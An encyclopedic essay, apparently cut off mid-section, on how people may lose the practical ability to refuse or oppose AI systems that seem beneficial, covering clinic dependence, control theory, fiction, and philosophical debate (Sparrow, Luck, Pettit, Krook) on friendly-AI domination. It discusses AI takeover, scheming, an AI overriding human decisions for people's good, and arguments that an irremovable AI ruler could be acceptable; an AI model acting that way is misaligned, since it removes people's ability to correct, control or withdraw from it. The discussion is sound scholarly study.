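# Losing the Ability to Refuse or Oppose AI Systems That Seem Beneficial

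## What it means to be able to refuse an AI system

The *ability to refuse* an AI system is a person's or organisation's practical power to decline it, stop using it or overrule it, with consequences they can bear. People can lose this ability even if the system isn't hostile, because they may accept its help until they can't do without it, can't judge it, or no longer want to refuse it. Storytellers and AI researchers have described this prospect since at least the 1940s, and people still disagree about whether it would be harmful if the system kept serving everyone well.

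Suppose a clinic that reads chest scans bought a program some years ago that marks suspicious shadows and proposes a diagnosis. The contract lets any doctor switch the program off, and the screen has a button for this, but nobody uses it. The program finds tumours that tired doctors miss, and it works so fast that the clinic now books twice as many patients as its doctors could handle unaided. When two senior radiologists retired, the managers did not replace them. The younger doctors learned the job with the program's markings already on the image. If they switched it off, they would have to start cancelling appointments within a day, and they would trust their own readings less than they had trusted the program's.

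### Right, means, judgement and will

The clinic's staff still have a formal right to refuse under the contract. That right is the easiest part of refusal to check, but here it is very little evidence of whether they could refuse in practice.

The clinic has lost most of its ability to refuse the program. Refusing takes doctors, time and another way of getting the scans read, and the clinic has let all three run down. It has become dependent, meaning that doing without the program is now much harder than it would have been if the clinic had never adopted it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe how an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, and still find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Their test is whether the organisation could reverse the delegation in practice.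 They do not think the outcome is inevitable, because an independent fallback, some retained expertise and a rehearsed changeover all make stopping easier. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but a clinic could easily measure its own dependence by running for a day without the program and counting the patients it sends home.

Judgement is the ability to recognise when to refuse. The clinic might have the means to refuse, with two retired radiologists on call, but never ring them because nobody notices that the program has been missing one kind of tumour since the new scanner arrived. Deskilling (the loss of a human skill because a machine now exercises it) weakens both the means and the judgement, because a doctor who cannot read a scan without the program's marks can neither replace the program nor tell when it needs replacing.

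Being able to refuse also requires the will to do so. A doctor may see the program's error and sign the report anyway, because overriding the program takes an hour of paperwork or because following it has become a habit. The will to refuse is harder to pin down than the other components, since someone who chooses not to refuse a good service has not obviously lost anything. Contentment differs from a lost will in how the person would act if things went wrong. A doctor who likes the program still has the will to refuse if she would drop it when its error rate doubled, but not if she would go on signing. On an ordinary working day, a doctor who has lost the will to refuse behaves the same as one who still has it.

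A fifth thing, the *ability to oppose*, extends beyond one clinic. It is the power of many people acting together to contest, restrict or remove a system. This power can survive after individuals have lost the ability to refuse. Even if no single clinic could afford to drop the program, a medical regulator could order every clinic to keep a quota of unaided readings, and then none would lose patients to its neighbours by complying. The ability to oppose can also be missing when individuals can still refuse. Each patient might be able to ask for a human reader, while patients as a group have no organisation through which to demand that the clinics train any.

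### What control consists of

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people and their goals, whereas most writing about "loss of control" concerns people losing control of the AI itself. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is some desired state of the world. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. The paper also distinguishes the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to achieve it. In the example, the clinic is the entity, and its doctors, scanners and software together make up the system.

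On this account, control has four requirements. The entity must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. Its system must run a control loop, repeatedly sensing its surroundings, deciding and intervening. The system also needs what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with any disturbances that arise. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, as does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

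The judgement needed for refusal belongs to the sensing and deciding parts of the loop. Here Chin and colleagues draw on Conant and Ashby's theorem that a good regulator needs a good model of what it regulates. A doctor whose whole idea of a healthy lung came from the program's markings has no independent model to check the program against. Chin and colleagues also describe a person who has to oversee an assembly process too complex for them. The overseer freezes and does nothing, and the oversight predictably fails. The will to refuse has a counterpart in their distinction between intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, and effective variety, which is what it will do. In a clinic with two doctors who could read scans unaided but never do, unaided reading is part of the clinic's intrinsic variety but not its effective variety.

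Collective opposition fits this account too, because an entity can be a person, a firm, a research community or a whole country, and each can lose control separately. A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals on the disputed matter, even though each of its members can. In one example, a trade union at a delivery company expands what the drivers can do, which the managers may see as a source of trouble.

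The definition of control does not cover the ability to refuse. It uses a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system would reliably reach it. An entity controls a goal if it has a system available for which the answer is "yes." By that standard, the clinic controls its diagnoses as long as the program keeps running, even though it cannot refuse the program. To be able to refuse, the clinic also needs another system *s*′, without the program, for which *f*(*g*, *s*′) is "yes" and to which it could switch without unbearable hardship. A useful AI system can therefore strengthen control over an outcome while weakening the ability to refuse a particular means to it.

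A clinic director could reasonably answer that this was a good trade. Chin and colleagues lend some support to that view when they hold that control is always relative to a level, as when a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. They also cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in one area tends to go with less in another. Perhaps the clinic gave up control over reading scans and gained control over its patients' health. That seems right as long as the staff still choose what the program is for and could change course, but it fails in the extreme case. If a program diagnosed and treated every patient correctly whatever the staff did, good health would be as certain as the sunrise. By the definition, the staff would have no control over it, even though they had everything they wanted.

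### Why a helpful system gives no warning

In a hostile takeover, a capable AI system with its own goals overrides people who object. The people may lose, but they know they have an opponent. Chin and colleagues observe that discussions of AI loss of control are typically about takeover, while some sources describe "scheming", in which a system covertly works against its overseers. Neither describes the clinic, where young doctors lost their skill in reading scans without anyone taking it from them. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check loses some control over its verdicts, but no machine gains that control. When such losses spread through the economy, culture and the state, researchers call the process gradual disempowerment.

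Three different properties look alike to the doctor. A system is *seemingly beneficial* if its users have good reason to welcome its help, whether or not it serves them well in the long run. The clinic's program might also be beneficial in fact, if its patients are healthier after twenty years because of it. Or it might be harmful on balance without anyone intending it, if it found more tumours but also sent many people for operations they did not need, and nobody counted the operations. A *feigning* system behaves well because good behaviour serves some other end, and it will stop when that end no longer requires it.

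The remedies also differ. An investigator who exposes a system that only pretends to be beneficial gives its users a reason to refuse it, and they then need a way to do so. If the system is honest and useful, the investigator has nothing to expose. Each correct diagnosis gives users a good reason to rely on the program a little more, and their reliance builds up this way.

People generally begin to resist after they are harmed, as when patients change doctors after a misdiagnosis or tenants organise after a rent rise. A system that behaves well gives them no such reason to resist, and if it does begin to do harm, they may notice late. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators, which confirm a trend only after it has ended, among the ways that sensing fails. Deaths from missed tumours are one such indicator. By the time they appear in the clinic's figures, the last doctors able to read a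 scan unaided may have left. People may also need to refuse a system when no one has bad intentions, for example if the supplier triples its price or an update changes how the program treats a rare disease.

The problem grows as people hand over more decisions. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop because it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at a gym because it has worked out that the passenger would benefit from exercise. This last car is a small-scale example of a *friendly AI*, a very capable AI that is well disposed to humans though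 its goals may not match theirs exactly.

Yampolskiy concludes that people can either be controlled by AI or keep control themselves, and that neither option gives them both control and safety. His argument concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and the dilemma does not apply to a clinic. Even for the worst case, he gives little attention to his own intermediate examples, cars that interpret an order but still wait for one. He would need to show that such arrangements cannot last. He acknowledges that losing control to AI means people are no longer in charge, which need not be a catastrophe. Republican political philosophers use the term "domination" for exposure to power that one does not control, and they count it as a wrong even when the power is never used.

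### How the idea arose

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) is the classic fictional version of this worry. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival shop opens, staffed by sleek black "humanoids". A single brain on a distant planet controls them under a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Every home gets a free trial. The humanoids ask Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for their service, and when he refuses, the one in his office politely invites him to consult his own attorney.

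Underhill keeps his formal right to refuse, but within days he loses the means to use it. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him that he need not work. A customer wants her money back on last week's android. The bank has seen the humanoids' deposit and will lend Underhill nothing more. The advice about the attorney is also becoming less useful, since lawyers in the capital are already closing their offices. A humanoid has told him, "You have no choice, really," without threatening him. He has lost that choice mostly because his neighbours have accepted the humanoids, so the story is as much about the loss of collective opposition as about one man losing his means to refuse.

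Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* recounts that the humanoids also operate on the brains of people who find their protection frustrating, removing both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the result as a world that forbids anything dangerous, exciting or new. The surgery makes the story a less exact warning than its opening pages suggest, because machines that operate on people who object are ordinary tyrants, if kindly ones. The harder case is one in which nobody objects, so nobody needs the operation.

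By 1970 the idea had reached AI researchers. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported for *Life* magazine on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and interviewed Marvin Minsky, a leading AI scientist at MIT. Minsky told him that once computers got control, people might never get it back: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." That remark became famous, but another of his answers is more relevant to refusal. When Darrach asked why people could not just unplug a machine that got out of hand, Minsky replied that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy would be like cutting off its food supply, and that the Russians, only about three years behind, would then have the Americans at their mercy. He was describing a *withdrawal cost*, the loss from giving up a system already in use, and how a rival makes that loss greater.

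Darrach's article needs to be read with care, since it calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and has Minsky predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Darrach's own observations about dependence have held up better. He noted that doctors were starting to rely on computer diagnosis, and that telephone networks, power grids, airlines and food distribution would face breakdown if someone disconnected their computers. He also worried that a future autonomous computer might, without any malice, write a program that overrode the ethical instructions its makers had given it.

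The best-known statement of the problem is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs and set out his case against technology in a 1995 manifesto. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reproduced the passage in a 2000 essay in *Wired* magazine. Kaczynski argued that people would drift into such dependence on machines that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, because those decisions would bring better results than human ones. Eventually, he thought, switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He did not suppose that people would deliberately hand power to machines or that machines would seize it. Joy condemned the killings but took the argument seriously. He thought there was still time to change course, but warned, in a line that Yampolskiy quotes, that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching".

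Minsky and Kaczynski both conclude that people would have no choice because switching everything off at once would do so much harm. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a society that could not survive a sudden stop might survive a planned withdrawal over ten years if it had kept some fallbacks and some people who knew how to use them. Darrach thought in 1970 that dependence on computers was already irreversible, and in one sense he has been right, since no industrial country has gone back to running its telephone network without them. But telephone companies have replaced the machines they used in 1970 many times, so an organisation can still be able to refuse one supplier's system long after it has lost the ability to refuse all systems of that kind.

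## Whether rule by a friendly AI is a harm if nobody can refuse it

Minsky meant his remark about pets as the lucky outcome, and many people who worry about very capable AI now work towards a version of it. The Friendly AI problem, as they call it, is how to build a superintelligence (an intellect far better than people at almost everything) that stays well disposed to humanity. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) supposes that they succeed and the machines stay kind, but nobody can overrule them or switch them off. He argues that people would then be slaves, however well the machines treated them.

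### Sparrow's case against a kind master

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of republicanism. In this tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, a free person is someone without a master. Pettit says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that are otherwise open to the other.

According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), interference includes more than force. An agent can interfere by removing an option, by attaching a penalty that turns it into a different option, by misleading the person about it, or by credibly threatening to do any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks and isn't punished, but in Pettit's view she had latitude without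 liberty, because she spoke with her employer's permission.

Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. Thomas Hobbes thought that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin therefore required every option to be an open door, including those the person would never choose. Pettit adds that open doors are worth much less if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. His argument counters the easiest defence of a friendly AI, which is that people under its rule could be content and have every option open. They would still depend on the AI to keep those options open.

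In Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, interference is arbitrary if the agent chooses it at will and nothing forces the agent to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". An AI that was certain to serve people's interests could claim that its power was not arbitrary in the older sense, but that power would still be uncontrolled.

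Sparrow anticipates the objection that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's good, and replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Freedom has to be resilient, meaning that it would survive a stronger party's change of mind, so power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. Pettit calls this contestation, which requires that people be able to challenge, more or less effectively, decisions that do not reflect their interests or ideas. Sparrow writes that power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A friendly AI might justify itself well, but most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, which is why they want it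 to be friendly.

Sparrow doubts that a better design would solve this. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed machines that find out what people want and help them get it, much as a civil service carries out a parliament's decisions. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he thinks a superintelligent civil service would obey only as long as it wished to. Engineers might instead give the AI a lasting desire never to turn against people. It could still harm them if it wanted to, and for Sparrow that is enough for domination, though he admits that the case of a ruler certain never to want to harm people strains republican intuitions. He accepts that people would stay free if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because it was incapable of wanting to. But he doubts that engineers could achieve this, and he wonders whether such a machine would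 count as an agent. He also warns that fixing an AI's motives makes any mistake in them more dangerous, as with Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that is built to make paperclips and uses people as raw material.

Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough check for domination. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without any reason for fear or deference. Sparrow argues that nobody could do this with a superintelligence. People would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it hard to plan their lives while worrying about how it might react. This is the weakest part of his case, because flattering an AI would be pointless if its kindness did not depend on flattery. But the test doesn't need this claim, since Pettit asks whether another's power gives people good reason for fear or deference, not whether they feel any. A defiant person or a cheerful population would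 therefore fail the test if they had no protection against their ruler, while a timid person who was protected could pass.

Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of AI research leading to superintelligence, concern for human freedom gives people strong reason to halt the research that might lead there. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether the risk is real. He also concedes that people should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances, but says the benefits would have to be "spectacular" to justify the loss of freedom. He never says how spectacular, which leaves a gap in his argument. Someone with a fatal illness that only a superintelligence could cure might set the bar lower than he does.

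The argument also requires the dominating party to be an agent. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. He applies this definition to people, companies and states and does not discuss AI, but the definition does not require a living body. A superintelligence would easily qualify. The clinic's scan-reading program probably would not, but the company that sells it would. A clinic that could not do without the program would therefore have a republican complaint against the company.

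### Luck's comparison with God

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument as a set of premises, roughly as follows.

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

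The argument for premise 3 is that anyone who objects to domination should object to the existence of anything that could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices, and that a friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.

Luck then replaces the AI with God. If the argument works for the AI, it seems that people should also want God not to exist. This is a problem for people Luck calls pro-theists, who would like God to exist whether or not they believe God does. They have to find a relevant difference between God and the AI or give up one of the argument's premises.

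Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, to avoid disputes about particular religions. Swinburne derives God's goodness from these attributes, because a being who knows what is best and cannot be swayed by anything irrational will always do what is best. Luck's argument requires only a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI. This God must be able to intervene in the world but might never do so.

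Luck asks whether each of Sparrow's reasons also applies to God, and finds no relevant difference on any of them. God would interfere only with good intentions, but people would have no control over the interference. God might consult them before sending a flood, but they could never remove God from power. They also could not look God in the eye as equals. Sparrow's doubt that a machine with fixed friendly motives is an agent seems a more promising difference, but God by definition cannot want anything immoral or irrational, and people usually still regard God as an agent. Luck adds that his readers presumably cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too.

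A pro-theist might still say that God is good by nature, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and could fail. Republican theory offers some support for this distinction. Simpson notes in a footnote that Pettit accepts that an internal restraint can prevent domination if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. Perhaps God's inability to do wrong is disabling in this way. But a God who cannot do wrong might still act against people's interests when that is right, and they would have no say in it. Luck thinks the same is true of the best kind of AI.

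Which premise a reader must give up, if any, depends on what they already believe. Someone who hopes that there is no God, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel did in *The Last Word* (1997), can accept Luck's comparison and keep every premise. A pro-theist who thinks that perfectly secure goodness removes domination must deny that God's power is arbitrary. Premise 3 then fails for God and for any AI whose goodness is equally secure. A reader who agrees with Berlin that people are free until somebody actually interferes with them will reject premise 2. Luck suggests that a pro-theist who accepts everything Pettit says about freedom should give up premise 1.

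Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity invent technologies that make people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates sentient life everywhere. In the other the AI can act against human interests when it is right to do so, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want *optimal freedom*, which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right.

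Such an AI would not stop every wrong. Luck says it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly but right to stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette, because only preventing the second harm is worth the loss of freedom. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, since abolishing it would deprive children of good care and intimacy. She wants parents to keep that power as small as raising a child allows. An AI that followed her rule would need a way to tell how much freedom it was leaving people, and researchers have proposed mathematical measures of human power that might help.

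The alien example does not fully support Luck's argument. It gives a good reason not to want an AI that does whatever humanity asks, but republicans can accept that reason because they do not object to interference as such. Police officers may stop a violent man, for example, and courts and voters can restrain the police. Luck has to show that the AI which stops the attack must also be one that nobody can remove. His example comes close to showing this only because he makes all of humanity corrupt, leaving no decent people to hold the AI to account. Parents are not a clear precedent either, because courts can take children away from them and their authority ends when the children grow up.

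Luck compares deciding whether to build a superintelligence to deciding whether to board a plane. If even the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds. Sparrow's argument implies that a friendly AI would be like that hijacking. If Luck is right, the best outcome may be acceptable, and people have to estimate the chances of the other outcomes. Luck does not say that anyone should build a friendly superintelligence, and he is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

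### Whether everyone is under domination already

Sparrow assumes that people are free now, or could be, and would lose their freedom under a friendly AI. Thomas Simpson's objection to Pettit challenges that assumption. Suppose a slave has three masters, and it takes at least two of them to interfere with him. One wants to, but the other two are kind and refuse. The slave is clearly at the mercy of the kind masters, since the interference would go ahead if either changed his mind. Simpson argues that the slave would still not be free if the hostile master became kind too. The slave would be wise to stay on good terms with all three, and only their goodwill would restrain them, which is not enough for freedom on Pettit's principle.

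Simpson gives the real example of a Dalit, a man from the caste once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well in India that the upper castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Even if everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste, they could still band together against him, and only their convictions stop them. The same is true of anyone who lives among other people, including presidents and generals. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free if Pettit is right about what freedom requires.

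Republicans cannot easily reply that unorganised groups have no power, because they rely on the people to restrain the state, by revolution if necessary, and nobody can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson compares the people to holidaymakers who could form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer, and who have the power to save him even before they link arms. If the people have this sort of power over the government, they also have it over each individual. If they lack it, the state dominates everyone. Simpson resolves this by accepting that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue, so someone can be free among neighbours who could attack him, provided that they are firmly disposed not to. A defender of friendly AI could likewise argue that people can be free under an AI that could harm them, provided that it is firmly disposed not to.

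Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who might form a team do not yet have the powers of one. They imagine a woman who jogs the same route through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could overpower her, and perhaps two of them would each like to, but they cannot do it unless each knows that the other is willing and they share an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, anyone who sounded out strangers about an attack would seriously risk exposure. A black customer who enters a café full of white people in the early twentieth-century American South is in a different position. If everyone there knows that the rest will back whoever orders him out, they already have power over him, and they dominate him even if they let him stay.

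By the same reasoning, the people can control a government without dominating individuals. Citizens may know that others will join them in resisting a coup, but they would meet condemnation if they tried to organise the persecution of a random neighbour. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes what an existing agent can do from the mere possibility that such an agent will come to exist, and he counts only the first as domination. He points out that drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this does not enable them to jointly attack cyclists.

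This seems a good answer to the claim that everyone is always under domination, though it is less reassuring for the slave. Lovett and Pettit admit that the three masters could easily become a capable team, and that the slave might reasonably fear them even before that happened. Simpson answered in *Freedom and Trust* (2019), and Pettit was still defending his and Lovett's reply in September 2026.

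A single superintelligence would need no accomplices, so this reply would not apply to it. It would have the power to interfere as soon as nobody could stop it. The closest parallel is the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant, which Simpson discusses in a footnote. The giant has overwhelming strength and spends his days foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks that the giant dominates the people around him without making them less free. Simpson says that the example does not show republican freedom to be impossible, because no such giants exist and a state might be able to protect people from one. A friendly superintelligence would be like the giant, except that no state could restrain it. Several weaker AI systems would be more like the three masters, and much would depend on how easily they could discover a common aim and agree on a plan. Copies of the same model might find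 that easier than strangers in a park would.

Even if Simpson is right that freedom rests on virtue, a machine's virtue might not be enough. He quotes Hobbes's observation that the weakest person can kill the strongest by conspiring with others. Neighbours are vulnerable to one another, which gives each of them a reason besides decency to behave well. A superintelligence would have no such reason, so its good behaviour would depend entirely on its decency.

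The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. As Pettit reports his view, people object to being ranked below another human individual, and a collective body such as a state cannot outrank anyone. Kolodny was not writing about AI, but if an AI cannot outrank a person either, a friendly one would do no wrong of this kind, although the people directing it might. Pettit objects that this view overstates what goodwill can fix. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be wholly well disposed towards her and perhaps to regret having the power, but most people today would also want to change the law.

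### Pets, mothers and the case for accepting care

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, has welcomed the outcome that Sparrow fears. Luck quotes him as saying in 2015 that people want "to be the family pet" and to have someone take care of them all the time. Pets are an awkward model, since owners decide whether an animal may breed and when to put it down, often for their own convenience. But there is a serious argument behind the joke. Many people now live under a boss who can dismiss them at will, a violent husband, or a police force that answers to nobody. A friendly AI strong enough to rule everyone could free them from all of these, though they would then have a single master, one that never hurt them.

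Republicans should find this argument uncomfortable, because they hold that domination comes in degrees, and a kind ruler might reduce the total. Pettit once wondered, in a passage that Luck quotes, whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he had described. But his theory has an answer, because ordinary states raise the same problem. A state protects its citizens from one another but becomes a danger to them itself, so republicans give citizens a share of control over it through elections, courts and a free press. Pettit also proposes a "tough-luck test", which requires that people who lose out from a public decision can be confident that the cause was bad luck and not a hostile will, because they share control over those who decide. Under a friendly AI, they might be right to blame bad luck, but they would have only the AI's character to rely on. The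 case for accepting its rule is therefore strongest where people now have little control over their government. It is weaker in a working democracy, which could use AI against violent husbands without putting it beyond voters' control.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks a mother is a better model than a pet owner for how a smarter AI should treat people. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that trying to keep AI systems submissive would not work once they were much smarter than people, and he proposed giving them something like maternal instincts instead. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He acknowledged that he did not know how engineers could give AI systems such instincts.

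A mother is in one respect a better model for a friendly AI than a pet owner, because she usually wants her child to grow up and manage without her. An AI with a full maternal instinct would try to give people back the ability to refuse it. But people might never catch up with the AI's abilities the way a child catches up with its mother's.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University who also spoke at the conference, disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Luck's use of parenting runs into a similar difficulty. He grants that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and that this may justify a power over children that nobody should have over adults. Hinton's use of the word "control" is also doubtful. A baby's crying works only because the mother cares. On Pettit's account, she permits this influence, so it gives the baby no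 control over her. Human societies also do not rely on maternal instinct alone, since relatives and courts can step in when a mother neglects her child. Nobody could step in for humanity if a maternal AI neglected it. Mothers also tend to favour their own children, and a government that built a maternal AI might want it to favour that government's own people.

Hinton could reply that these objections are irrelevant if people are going to lose control of AI anyway, because they would then have to choose between a superior that cares about them and one that does not. Goodwill would then matter a great deal, and Lovett and Pettit agree that someone with a kind master may be better off than someone with a cruel one. This is a good reason to want a caring AI in case people lose control, but it does not justify giving up control that they could keep.

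### Consent that nobody can take back

Perhaps people could make a friendly AI's rule legitimate by agreeing to it. Adults give up freedoms when they join an army or take monastic vows. If people understood what the AI was and accepted the loss of freedom in exchange for its care, it is hard to say who would have wronged them.

In the simplest case, which Simpson takes from Pettit's theory, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice on terms he set, so she does not dominate him. She would dominate him if she kept the key longer because she thought it was good for him. A population could lend an AI very large powers in this way and remain free, as long as the AI returned them when asked.

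Philosophers disagree about whether consent can go further than this. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because others respect his choices for the sake of his liberty, and the sale ends it. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free society would allow the sale. Permanence alone cannot make consent worthless, since a kidney donor's consent is valid even though the kidney cannot be returned. But the donor agreed to a single operation that a surgeon could describe beforehand, whereas someone who accepts a permanent ruler is agreeing to decisions that nobody has thought of yet. Her consent might mean that the people who installed the ruler did her no wrong, but it does much less to justify a decision thirty years later that overrides something she has since come to care about.

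Irrevocable consent therefore still has some moral weight, but it does not leave people free. On Pettit's account, domination depends on who controls the power now, so someone who sold himself into slavery is dominated like any other slave. Nozick's followers could accept this and still call the arrangement legitimate.

People who wanted an AI ruler that nobody could remove would also need everyone to agree, since no one can give away another person's freedom. A referendum would bind those who voted against the AI and people not yet born. Pettit wants citizens to be able to amend their constitution, perhaps by a large majority, but not in a way that lets one group take power over the rest. A vote for an irremovable ruler would also take away later voters' power to amend the constitution. Joshua Krook has likened growing reliance on AI to a conservatorship, or court-ordered guardianship, but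 a judge can end a conservatorship.

People would have to judge whether the AI was friendly, possibly on evidence that came mostly from the AI itself. If the AI deceived them, Pettit would count that as interference. Their satisfaction afterwards would prove little, since Berlin's prisoner might come to love his cell, and the humanoids in Williamson's story could remove a person's wish to rebel.

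A friendly AI might offer to step down whenever a majority asked it to. This would be far better than no offer, and a truly friendly AI might keep its word. But a superintelligence could also refuse, so people could withdraw their consent only with its permission. The drinker would be in the same position if his friend were so strong that he could never take the key from her. With weaker systems, people can make sure they are still able to withdraw, as a clinic does if it keeps enough doctors to read its scans without AI.

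## The view that accepted help wears away the ability to refuse

A clinic that wants to be able to stop using its AI has to keep its doctors in practice, and pay for that practice during the years when the AI works well. Several writers expect that people usually won't pay for this. They argue that each decision to accept help can be sensible, while together these decisions leave people unable to refuse it. This can happen even if the AI isn't powerful enough to resist anyone.

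Krook gives the fullest version of the argument in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025). He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of human tasks by itself, and assumes it acts in humanity's best interests. He thinks people would stop running their own lives even if the system's values matched theirs perfectly.

### Krook's four assumptions

Krook first assumes that people have free will and autonomy, and that no reward could make up for losing autonomy. He defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's life, from one's own motives, without outside control. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have second-order desires, which are desires about what to want, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes.

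Krook defends the claim that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy by recalling how slaveholders in the American South justified slavery by saying that the people they enslaved were happy. He answers with Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's testimony is good evidence that the slaveholders misread what they saw, but it does not establish Krook's claim. People accept small losses of autonomy all the time, as patients do when they let a surgeon decide where to cut. The rest of Krook's argument does not need such an absolute claim, because people can lose the ability to refuse AI whether or not a reward could make up for the loss.

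Krook's second assumption is that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. He cites scores on the US medical licensing exam, which rose from 50% for GPT-3 to 90% for GPT-4, and a 2025 estimate by Kwa and colleagues that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every seven months. METR, the research group behind that estimate, reported a faster pace in January 2026. This evidence strongly supports the assumption for tasks whose results can be checked. But Krook also has in mind decisions about whom to date and what job to do, and exam scores are weak evidence of how well an AI would make them.

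Krook's third assumption is that people will hand over more and more decisions until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves. His evidence so far is mostly about small matters. Tinder is testing a feature that picks matches for its users, and the head of Bumble, another dating app, has considered letting users' chatbots date each other to find out which users are compatible. People seem more selective about weightier matters. In a survey by Seabrooke, Krook and colleagues, members of the public were willing to rely on a chatbot for advice about tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not about divorce.

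This assumption leads to what Krook calls a catch-22. People can insist on deciding for themselves and do worse, or submit to the AGI and do better. His example is self-driving cars. Insurance data show that Waymo's driverless cars have 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook then imagines a car built to prevent all harm, which might not let its owner drive to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night.

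This car may have misjudged her interests, since she may think the party is worth the risk. A car that gave the party its proper weight would make the dilemma worse, because the better an AI understands what someone cares about, the more she gives up each time she overrules it. The dilemma leaves out a middle option, in which she hears the car's advice but decides for herself. She loses nothing this way as long as she and the car agree, but it is unclear whether she could keep making the final decision for years.

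Krook's fourth assumption is that she could not, because once machines make important decisions, institutions will come to prefer machine decisions and resist human ones. He compares the result to the conservatorship under which the singer Britney Spears lived from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her daily schedule and whether she could marry, while she continued to tour the world and perform complicated shows.

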